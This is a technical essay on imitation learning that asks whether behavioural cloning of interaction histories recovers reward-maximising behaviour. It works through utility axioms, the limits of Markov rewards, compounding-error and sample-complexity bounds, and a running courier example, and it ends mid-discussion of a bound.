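# Can reward-maximising behaviour be recovered by imitating interaction histories?

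## What would it mean to recover reward maximisation from recorded behaviour?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of another agent's behaviour. That agent, the demonstrator, may be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained system. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the field's earliest successes. Its small neural network, with a single hidden layer of five units, learned to steer a vehicle from images. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, began from a network fitted to human play. Developers also use imitation learning when they train language models on questions paired with expert answers.

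Demonstrators usually act for a purpose, such as staying on the road or winning a game of Go. Reinforcement learning, a neighbouring branch of the field, expresses such a purpose as a number to be maximised, called the reward. Does an agent trained on a good record of behaviour, but never given the reward, learn to maximise it? The question has several readings, and we need some vocabulary to separate them.

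### Agents, histories and rewards

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new observation and, in most formulations, a reward, which measures how good the last step was. An interaction history is the sequence of observations, actions and, if they were recorded, rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a rabbit on a two-by-two grid. The rabbit moves east for a reward of 0, north to a carrot for +10, and then west into a hazard for −100. If the rewards are removed, the history still contains the moves to the carrot and into the hazard, but nothing in it shows which was better.

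A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write it as a function π of the history so far and the latest observation. They write the environment as a function e that gives the probability of the next observation after each history. Together the two functions fix how likely any history of n steps is:

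Pr(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ᵢ e(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ)

Each factor in the product belongs to either the environment or the agent, which matters when training on such records.

Conditioning on everything that has ever happened is unwieldy, so much of the theory uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process. In plain words, this is a world that is always in one of a set of situations, or states, and the agent can see which. The agent picks an action. The reward and the chances of each next state then depend only on the present state and that action, however the agent got there. In symbols, and with a change of letters from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, it is a tuple

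M = (S, A, P, r, H)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of arriving in s′ after taking a in s, r(s, a) the reward, and H the horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode. P also supplies the probabilities of the starting state. A policy now needs only the present state, and we can write it π(a | s). In principle the simplification costs nothing, because one can always let the "state" be the whole history.

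The value of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average, where the average runs over the agent's random choices and the environment's:

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ], with actions drawn from π

When the interaction has no fixed end, this sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a γ below 1 keeps the total finite (so long as the individual rewards are bounded) and favours reward that comes sooner. At γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

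Another of Santana's examples shows why value depends on the whole course of action. An agent is on one of two patches of ground, A or B. From A, the action "move" reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. The only reward is +1 for each step on which the agent chooses to stay in B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that starts in A and keeps trying to move earns nothing until it reaches B, but its policy has a value of about 8.8, found by solving v = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × v). The first step never earns a reward, so the policy would appear worthless in a record that ended there.

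### Training on the record

The most direct way to use a demonstrator's histories is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The developer cuts the histories into pairs of a state and the action that the demonstrator took there, (s₁, a₁) to (s_m, a_m), and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The learner searches some class of policies Π, for instance every policy that a given neural network can express by varying its weights. The standard objective for discrete actions is the log-loss:

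π̂ = the π in Π that minimises −∑ᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Each term is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Minimising the sum is the same as maximum likelihood, which means picking the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. Santana derives this by treating the pairs as independent draws, though steps in one history are not independent. The same result follows without this assumption, because only the agent's factors in the product formula for the probability of a history depend on π. The environment's factors therefore drop out of the maximisation, and the same sum remains.

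This objective contains no reward, and neither do the histories that Foster and colleagues study, although their learner aims to come close to the demonstrator's value under a reward it never observes. Sources differ on how good the demonstrator has to be. Santana presents cloning as assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally, while Foster and colleagues allow it to follow any policy. The disagreement is mostly about purpose, because the log-loss is well defined even for a poor demonstrator, and optimality matters only to someone who wants the copy to be good at the task. The theory relies more on realisability, the assumption that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. The guarantees for cloning address whether a low log-loss ensures a high value.

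In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards and needs no demonstrator. It tries actions, observes the rewards they produce, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. The drawback is that it has to find good behaviour through its own exploration.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour as input and returns a reward function that would explain it, usually assuming that the behaviour is at least roughly optimal. Obtaining a policy then requires optimising the inferred reward as a separate step.

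### A courier with two routes

Suppose a courier carries parcels across a river and logs 100 trips, 80 by bridge and 20 by ferry. The bridge always takes 30 minutes, the ferry always takes 40, and nothing else changes between trips. Each trip is then a one-step decision problem, known as a bandit, and a policy's value is the average reward of its choices. If the reward is minus the number of minutes, the courier's policy has a value of −(0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40), or −32.

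A learner could recover the demonstrator's action frequencies, here the 80/20 split, by minimising the log-loss. For a policy that takes the bridge with probability p, the loss on the log is −80 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of about 50 at p = 0.8. A policy that takes the bridge 99 times in 100 is faster on average but has a loss of about 93. One that always takes the bridge is faster still, but its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the 20 recorded trips that did not use it. So the loss and the delivery times can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

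A learner could instead match the demonstrator's value. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the learner's value fall short of the demonstrator's by no more than a small ε. Its motivating case is a mathematics olympiad, where a problem has an enormous number of correct write-ups, differing even in wording and spacing, and any of them earns full marks. The learner therefore doesn't need to reproduce a particular expert's habits. In the courier example, with only two routes, the learner can average exactly 32 minutes only by copying the 80/20 split. But if there were also a 32-minute tunnel that appeared nowhere in the log, a learner that always used it would match the courier's average without ever doing what the courier did. The paper's criterion also allows the learner to do better than the demonstrator, so a learner that always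 took the bridge would satisfy it too.

Finding the demonstrator's reward is a separate goal, which here means working out what the courier cares about. Perhaps speed is all that matters and the 20 ferry trips were lapses. Perhaps the courier likes the crossing and will give up ten minutes for it now and then. Both accounts fit the log about equally well, but they lead to different predictions if a 25-minute tunnel opens. A courier who cares only about speed would then have no reason to take the ferry again, while one who likes the crossing still would. The reward can therefore be worth finding even when a good policy is already available. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a cost function for placing its feet from expert demonstrations, so that its planning could carry over to different terrain. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via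 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished finding the reward from matching value. They aimed to perform close to the expert as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, and accepted that they might never learn what that reward was. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already identifies the main obstacle to finding it, which is that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal.

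Recovery could also mean exceeding the demonstrator's value, as when always taking the bridge brings the average down from 32 minutes to 30. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) pursue this aim in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They object that inverse reinforcement learning typically looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, when the demonstrator may have had good intentions and carried them out badly. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) states the condition as J(π̂ | R\*) > J(D | R\*), where D stands for the demonstrations and R\* for the true reward. Because both sides are measured by the true reward, saving two minutes is an improvement only if time is what matters. If the courier enjoys the ferry enough, a learner that never takes it has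 done worse. Any claim to have beaten a demonstrator therefore involves a claim about the reward, whether the learner inferred it or someone else supplied it.

So far the order of the trips has not mattered. Suppose that the courier was new to the town, alternated between ferry and bridge for the first 40 trips, and then took the bridge for the remaining 60. The totals are still 80 bridge trips and 20 ferry trips. But the courier never had a habit of taking the bridge four times in five, so a learner that picks its route at random in those proportions copies an average of two phases and matches neither. The log now contains a learning history, the record of an agent getting better. A learner could try to reproduce how the courier learned, so that in another town it would try each route for a while and settle on the quickest. In the formal terms above, this takes a policy that depends on the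 history as well as the present state, because the courier's choices varied while the state was the same on every trip. Brown and colleagues use such records differently, treating a learner's gradual improvement as evidence about what it is trying to do. That could reveal the courier's preference for speed without revealing how the courier found the quickest route.

### Whether the imitator has goals of its own

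All five of these concern what the learner does or what it can report about the demonstrator. One can also ask whether a trained imitator has goals inside it. Suppose two programs reproduce the courier's last 60 trips exactly, so that their choices on those trips can't distinguish them. One consists only of the instruction to take the bridge. The other keeps a time estimate for each route and chooses the route with the lowest. If roadworks doubled the time on the bridge and both programs had that information, the second would switch to the ferry and the first would still take the bridge.

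How much this difference matters depends on what one takes a goal to be. Bowling and colleagues are uneasy with purely behavioural definitions, on which having a goal just means following the policy that defines it, because they think such definitions leave too little for computation to do. They would rather start from preferences over histories, stated before anything is known about the environment, so that the agent has to work out how to satisfy them. Osa and colleagues observe that the most compact description of many skills is a direct mapping from situation to action, but that for behaviour that involves planning far ahead, it may be the solution to an optimisation problem. This gives some reason to expect that a good enough imitator of a planner would contain something like an objective. The reason is weak, because Osa and colleagues are advising designers on how to represent a policy,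 and a network trained only to predict actions need not arrive at the compact description on its own.

Whether imitation can recover reward-maximising behaviour depends on which of these meanings of "recover" we use. A learner that copied the courier's 80/20 split perfectly would also match the average delivery time, but it might not have learned why the courier ever took the ferry.

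## When can preferences over histories be described as maximising a reward?

Every policy maximises some reward. If every step earns zero, all policies have the same value, so all of them are optimal. A reward can also single out one policy if that policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) does this by giving the agent +1 when it takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 when it takes any other. The policy is then the only optimal one, apart from variations in states that the agent never reaches. By this standard, a courier who always takes the bridge and a courier who throws every parcel into the river are both maximising a reward for what they do.

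A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot make a randomising policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out which sets of policies can be the optimal ones under such a reward. Each state must have its own set of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only from those actions, in any proportions. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too. Similarly, the courier's 80/20 split between bridge and ferry is optimal only if both routes earn the same reward, in which case always taking the ferry is also optimal.

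So it means little to say that one policy maximises a reward, unless the reward also has to rank the alternatives correctly. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If we define the task only by its best policy, walking straight into the fire is no worse than standing still at the start. Skalse and Abate add that, in practice, training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the flawed policies that training does find.

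### Four axioms

Suppose someone has preferences over histories. Because actions have uncertain results, the preferences must also cover probability distributions over histories, called lotteries. Write A ≿ B if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, A ~ B if they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms under which such preferences amount to maximising the average of some number assigned to each history.

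Completeness requires that A ≿ B or B ≿ A, for any A and B. The courier may prefer a fast day with one broken parcel to a slow day with none, prefer the reverse, or be indifferent, but may not call the two incomparable. Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A courier who prefers the bridge to the ferry, the ferry to the tunnel and the tunnel to the bridge violates transitivity.

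Independence requires that A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the courier prefers the bridge to the ferry, but the trip has a 30% chance of being cancelled. A cancelled trip is the same whichever route the courier had planned, so the courier should still plan to take the bridge.

Reasonable-looking goals can break the independence axiom. Suppose an employer wants the highest earnings, subject to an average of at most half a breakage a day. Route X earns 10 and breaks one parcel, while route Y earns 4 and breaks none, so the employer must prefer Y. If each route is mixed half and half with a day off, on which nothing is earned or broken, the preference reverses. The mixture with X averages earnings of 5 and half a breakage, which is within the limit, while the mixture with Y averages earnings of only 2. Bowling and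 colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can violate independence, and a variant of it to show that such goals can violate continuity.

Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Let A be a 30-minute trip, B a 40-minute trip and C a trip on which the parcel is lost. A courier who would accept a small enough risk of loss to save ten minutes is indifferent at some p, but no such p exists for a courier who would never accept any extra risk. The second courier's preferences are lexicographic, meaning that one criterion (time) matters only to break ties on another (risk of loss). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies preferences of this kind.

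The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each history, such that

A ≿ B exactly when the average of u under A is at least its average under B.

The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. We can build it by finding where the courier is indifferent between a certain outcome and a lottery. We can assign the 30-minute trip a utility of 1 and the lost parcel a utility of 0. If the courier is indifferent between a certain 40-minute trip and a lottery with a 99% chance of a 30-minute trip and a 1% chance of losing the parcel, the 40-minute trip has a utility of 0.99.

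### From a utility to a reward

A utility scores whole histories, whereas a reward arrives step by step. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, subtraction is enough to get from one to the other. For a step t that follows a history h, set

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split any reward for a whole sequence into increments that depend on the steps so far. Preferences that satisfy the four axioms can therefore be described by a reward without further assumptions.

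Bowling and colleagues regard this as a trivial solution, because computing the reward can require a complete memory of the past. They want to know when a Markov reward will do, meaning one that depends only on the latest observation and action. Their target is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a received reward. Their answer is a fifth axiom, called Temporal γ-Indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t placed in front of every history. The axiom requires that, for every step t and all lotteries A and B,

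1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The formula looks awkward because it has to express a statement about amounts using only indifference between lotteries. In terms of utilities it reduces to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). If A has a utility of 10, B has 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, the difference shrinks from 6 to 3. Now suppose γ(t) is 1, and a fair coin will decide whether the courier has a good day or a bad day. If one of the two days has to begin with a wait at the depot, the axiom requires the courier not to mind which, since the chance of having to wait is the same either way.

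The resulting theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that, with the empty history at zero,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

represents them. The proof that the axioms suffice is short. Take the utility that the first four axioms provide, define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t, and let B in the gap equation be the empty history. The equation then becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) u(h), which is the result. The theorem assumes that every comparison is available, and which of them would identify a particular reward is a separate question.

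The factor γ(t) acts as the discount factor, but it comes from the preferences and need not be constant. If it is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises total reward, or long-run average reward if the interaction never ends. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 can mark the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues leave aside hyperbolic discounting, under which a given delay matters less the further away it is. In one of their examples, a person may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, yet prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Adding the same hundred days of waiting to both options reverses the preference. Hyperbolic discounting therefore does not fit, because multiplying the difference in value between the options by numbers between 0 and 1 can shrink it or reduce it to zero but cannot change its sign.

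The preferences concern finite histories, but policies can run forever, so the argument needs a rule connecting the two. Bowling and colleagues count policy π₁ as at least as good as π₂ in a given environment if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery over histories that π₁ produces is always at least as good as the one from π₂. The order may switch back and forth before then, but if it never settles, the rule leaves the two policies unranked. This happens with an undiscounted reward when one policy's running total alternates between 1 and 0 while the other's stays at ½. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates assumptions of this kind, which connect preferences to policies and values, from the five axioms, and treats the choice among alternatives as open. So someone could accept all five axioms and still reject the theorem's conclusion about policies.

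### Rewards with a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier tried a condition that is easier to grasp. They call it memorylessness: if two lotteries start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both must not change which is better. One might expect this to produce an ordinary sum of rewards, but it yields

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h)

where m(t) can be any positive number. The reason lies in how far the four axioms determine a utility. Under memorylessness, the utility of a future and the utility of the same future with t in front rank all lotteries identically. Two such utilities can differ only in zero and unit, so t shifts the utility by some amount, r(t), and rescales it by some factor, m(t). Bowling and colleagues proved that their axiom about time is equivalent to memorylessness, given the other four, once γ(t) may exceed 1.

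The multiplier matters because it lets an early step change how much later ones count. Suppose that the ferry pays the courier 3, while the bridge pays 1 and comes with a badge that doubles the fee for the next leg. On that leg the hill road pays 5 and the valley road 4. Taken alone, the ferry beats the bridge and the hill beats the valley. But ferry and hill together earn 8, while bridge and valley earn 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. Such a preference is memoryless, since the hill is better with or without the badge, yet no plain sum over the four legs can represent it. (A designer could restore the sum by treating possession of the badge as part of the state.)

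To obtain a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity. It compares two futures, L and M, that start from the same state, when each is only one branch of a larger lottery:

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are any two pasts that lead to that state, and N and K are any other lotteries. Memorylessness only prevents the past from reversing the order of L and M, while additivity also prevents it from changing the size of the difference between them, which the other branches measure. The badge violates additivity because it doubles the difference between hill and valley. This framework still allows discounting, but treats it as part of the environment, as a chance that the interaction ends.

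If only the start and end states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating, the utility simplifies further to the difference between two numbers, one for each state. More general preferences can drop the expected sum and still allow a plan to be evaluated step by step. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the full history, but requires the decision-maker to agree with their future self once the next state is known. The rules for combining present with future and for weighing risks may then also depend on the past.

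### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose the courier's task is to cross the river and come back by a different route. The state records only whether the courier is outbound or returning. Taking the bridge then the ferry, or the ferry then the bridge, should beat using the same route twice. For bridge–ferry to beat bridge–bridge, returning by ferry must earn more reward than returning by bridge, but for ferry–bridge to beat ferry–ferry, it must earn less. No Markov reward satisfies both conditions, even with discounting, because discounting scales both return rewards equally.

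This is a version of an example from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent has two states and two actions and must choose each action in exactly one state. They give a similar task on a grid, "always move the same direction". Such cases are not rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included sets that no Markov reward could make exactly optimal, and the share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

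A reward that depends on history can express the courier's task by giving 1 on the return leg if the route differs from the outbound one. The preferences satisfy the original four axioms and violate only the one about time, since whether the ferry is the better way back depends on the route out. Adding the outbound route to the state would also work. Abel and colleagues are wary of this remedy in general, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that rewards defined on them may be hard to learn. In this task, however, the courier has to remember only the outbound route.

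A reward with memory can also represent one common form of risk aversion. For example, someone may prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A standard way to represent this preference is to maximise the average of a concave function of the total, such as its square root, so that each additional unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate, who consider this example, prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation over all possible histories. A reward with memory can do so by giving the increase in the square root of the total at each step.

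No reward, with or without memory, can reproduce the whole ranking produced by a variance penalty. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the problem to the axiom about time and suggest a richer state. A richer state is enough to make this policy optimal, but a variance penalty also violates independence. If each lottery is scored by its mean minus its variance, a certain 0 ties with an even chance of 0 or 2, since both score 0. Independence requires them to stay tied when each is mixed half and half with a certain 2, but the scores become 0 and 0.75. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) concludes more generally from the von Neumann–Morgenstern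 theorem that no objective can be equivalent both to an expected utility and to something that is not one.

Memory doesn't help either when a preference concerns something that histories leave out. Abel and colleagues describe a task that accepts one policy and rejects another, although they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so every reward gives them the same value. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, which seems reasonable, since nothing that happens could satisfy them.

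Skalse and Abate discuss an instruction that is harder to dismiss, "you should always be able to return to the start state". They show that for any one known environment, some Markov reward ranks policies as the instruction does, but no single reward does so in every environment. Even a reward that depended on the history would fail, because two environments can produce the same history when only one of them allows a return to the start state.

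### What choices can reveal

So far we have taken the preferences as given, but an imitator has only a record of choices. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. For example, someone who takes an apple when offered an apple or an orange has revealed a preference for the apple. *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?*, a question posted on an online forum, proposes applying this idea to policies trained by reinforcement learning, by observing their actions after various histories and checking whether the implied preferences satisfy the axioms.

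Choices can violate the axioms if they are observed across enough different menus. For example, a courier might choose the bridge over the ferry, the ferry over the tunnel, and the tunnel over the bridge. If we read each choice as a strict preference, these preferences violate transitivity. Testing independence requires menus that contain lotteries, such as a ferry with a one in ten chance of delay.

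The courier's log cannot reveal a cycle or test independence, because its 100 trips repeat a single menu of two certain outcomes. A longer record from one environment covers more situations, but each has its own fixed menu. If the demonstrator always acted the same way in the same situation, the +1 and −1 reward fits the record perfectly. If its actions varied, one can treat them as equally good or let the reward depend on the history. Since some reward fits any such record, the record cannot contradict the claim that the demonstrator was maximising a reward and gives that claim very little support.

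Testing the axioms requires changing the options, for instance by closing the bridge or opening a tunnel. The result also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If taking the bridge when the tunnel is open counts as a different outcome from taking it when the tunnel is closed, no outcome appears in two sets of options, so the choices can't form a cycle. The test works only if the description leaves out what else was on offer. But a courier who wants to keep a way back open cares about what else is on offer, and might fail the test without being confused.

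If a policy's choices satisfy the axioms, this shows only that it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, a point made in the forum question. Choices that violate the axioms are ambiguous too. Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices depart from the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. For example, a courier whose choices form a cycle might have no consistent preference, or might have misread the ferry timetable.

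## Does copying a demonstrator's actions earn the demonstrator's reward?

A perfect copy of a demonstrator earns the same expected total reward as the demonstrator, because both produce each history with the same probability. This holds for any reward function, so the learner doesn't need to know the reward. Real copies contain errors, however, and how much reward an error loses depends on what happens after it.

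### How a small error can grow

Supervised learning usually assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because the learner's actions influence which states it meets next. They showed that errors can then compound, and gave a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

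The bound is easy to derive when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that in the states the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a different action with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar territory. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. After that mistake the learner may be in a state that no record covers, where nothing limits its errors, and it can lose all the reward from step t to the end. Adding up the possible losses over an episode of H steps gives

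loss ≤ ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε × H(H + 1)/2

which is on the order of H²ε (or T²ε, in the notation of much of the literature).

Suppose the courier's van must pass 100 junctions and earns a reward of 1 for each junction it leaves by the right road. A copy of the courier takes a wrong turn with probability 0.001 at each junction, and once lost it never finds its way back. On average it loses about 4.9 of the 100. On a trip with 200 junctions, it loses about 18.8, nearly four times as much for twice as many junctions. A copy that rejoined the route straight after each wrong turn would lose only 0.1 on the shorter trip and 0.2 on the longer one.

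### Asking the demonstrator along the way

The copy gets lost because its training data contain no examples of lost vans. On-policy training supplies these examples by letting the learner act and asking the demonstrator what it would have done in the states the learner reached. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods in which control passes gradually from the demonstrator to the learned policy over several episodes. They tested both methods on a 3D racing game, with a human expert as demonstrator, and on Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as demonstrator, and reported improved performance on both games. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger, from 2011. It runs the current policy, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each state the policy visited, adds the answers to the training set, retrains, and repeats.

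To see what this can gain, let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Suppose also that one wrong action costs at most u if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine handing control from the learner to the demonstrator after 0 steps, after 1 step, after 2 steps, and so on up to H. Each policy in this sequence differs from the one before it in a single decision, which costs at most ε × u on average. There are H such differences, so

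loss ≤ u × H × ε

Training on mistakes helps only if the demonstrator knows how to recover from them. If the van loses at most three junctions' worth of reward getting back on course, the bound for the 100-junction trip is 0.3. But if a wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exit, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic in H again.

### Counting whole histories

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate per step. It does not specify how small that rate becomes after training on a certain number of histories, or whether it shrinks as the histories get longer. Foster and colleagues showed that the dependence on the horizon can disappear when the learner minimises the log-loss.

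A simple case contains most of the idea. Let the demonstrator be deterministic, and let the learner search a finite class Π of deterministic policies that includes the demonstrator's. The log-loss is infinite for any policy that disagrees with the record at even one step, so the learner will pick a policy that agrees with all n recorded histories. Consider a policy that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in more than a fraction q of the demonstrator's histories. The chance that none of its departures shows up in n independent histories is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−qn). Since there are at most |Π| such policies, the chance that any of them survives is at most |Π| × e^(−qn). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for q, we get

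q = ln(|Π|/δ)/n

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy follows the demonstrator from beginning to end in all but a fraction q of cases. In those cases it can lose at most R, the largest total reward that a history can earn. Hence

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ R × ln(|Π|/δ)/n

where π\* is the demonstrator's policy, π̂ is the learner's, and the horizon appears nowhere. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,700 recorded trips bring q down to 1%. If the courier earns a single unit for each completed delivery, the copy then loses at most 0.01 per trip, however many junctions the trip has. If the courier earns 1 per junction, R equals H, and the loss is at most 1 on a 100-junction trip and 2 on a 200-junction trip. This doesn't contradict the older bound. A 1% chance of going wrong anywhere on the trip simply leaves less room for error at each junction when there are more junctions.

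If the demonstrator randomises, no deterministic policy will agree with the record, and the proof has to compare probability distributions over whole histories. The usual measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = the sum over all histories z of (√P(z) − √Q(z))²

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they never overlap. (Some papers halve it.) Because minimising the log-loss is maximum likelihood for whole histories, standard results bring D² down in proportion to ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Up to constant factors, the loss in value is at most R × D² for a deterministic demonstrator. For one that randomises the leading term is R × D, which shrinks only with the square root of n.

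The result requires realisability, but the demonstrator needn't be good at the task. It also assumes a limit R on the total reward, and the loss is independent of the horizon H only if neither R nor ln|Π| grows with H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a lower bound on the loss of |S|H²/n after n episodes, where |S| is the number of states. This is consistent with the bound above because ln|Π| can grow with the horizon. If a policy may follow a different rule at every step, there are |A|^(|S|H) deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions, so ln|Π| is |S|H ln|A|. Substituting this into the bound above, with R = H, gives |S|H² ln|A|/n, which also grows with the square of the horizon. Independence from the horizon therefore requires something like a neural network that uses the same weights at every step, so that what it learns at one junction also applies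 at the next.

The lower bound holds even if the learner can act in the environment and query the demonstrator in every state it visits. Foster and colleagues likewise found that, with a realisable policy class and clean records, on-policy training cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. Suppose each trip starts on one of 1,000 streets at random, and the first turn decides whether the parcel arrives. After 500 trips, a learner that watched the courier and one that drove the van and asked questions have each encountered about 390 of the streets, and neither knows which way to turn on the rest. Knowing how the environment behaves can help more than querying the demonstrator. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* describes an algorithm that, given the transition probabilities and a deterministic demonstrator, reduces the H² factor to H^(3/2).

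Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with episodes of different lengths, including on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They found that, for a given number of recorded histories, the loss was largely independent of episode length.

The learner does not need to discover the reward. The bound holds for every reward function with the same range, because the learner gets close to the demonstrator's whole distribution over histories. A good copy of the courier matches the courier's average reward whether the reward is for speed, ferry crossings, or lost parcels. Foster and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any two policies some reward function makes their values differ by about as much as the distance between the policies allows. A guarantee for every possible reward therefore requires copying the demonstrator closely.

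### How many demonstrations a one-step task needs

Joshi and colleagues state the guarantee with explicit constants for tasks with a single step, such as answering a question, where the whole answer counts as one action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the policy in Π with the highest likelihood on m demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m, if the demonstrator is optimal

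loss ≤ √(6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m), for any demonstrator in Π

For a class of a million policies, δ = 0.05 and a target loss of 0.01, 6 ln(2|Π|/δ) = 6 ln(40 million) ≈ 105. An optimal demonstrator then has to supply about 10,500 examples (105/0.01), while an arbitrary one has to supply about 1.05 million (105/0.01²). Halving the target loss doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

An optimal demonstrator takes far less data to copy than an imperfect one because every answer it gives is a best answer, so the learner can get the proportions among those answers wrong without losing reward. The learner loses reward only when it gives an answer that the demonstrator never would, and the total probability of such answers is at most D². (For each of them P(z) is zero, so its term in the sum is Q(z), the probability that the learner gives it.) With an imperfect demonstrator, the proportions matter.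 Suppose the courier takes the 30-minute bridge 80% of the time and the 40-minute ferry otherwise. The bridge's frequency in a log of 100 trips will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, which changes the average trip time by 0.4 minutes. Reducing that error to 0.04 minutes takes 10,000 trips. If both routes took 30 minutes, an error in the frequency would not change the average.

Most demonstrators are neither perfect nor arbitrary, and Joshi and colleagues give a third bound that covers the range between. Ignoring constants, it is

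√(Δ × ln(|Π|/δ)/m) + ln(|Π|/δ) × ln(m)/m

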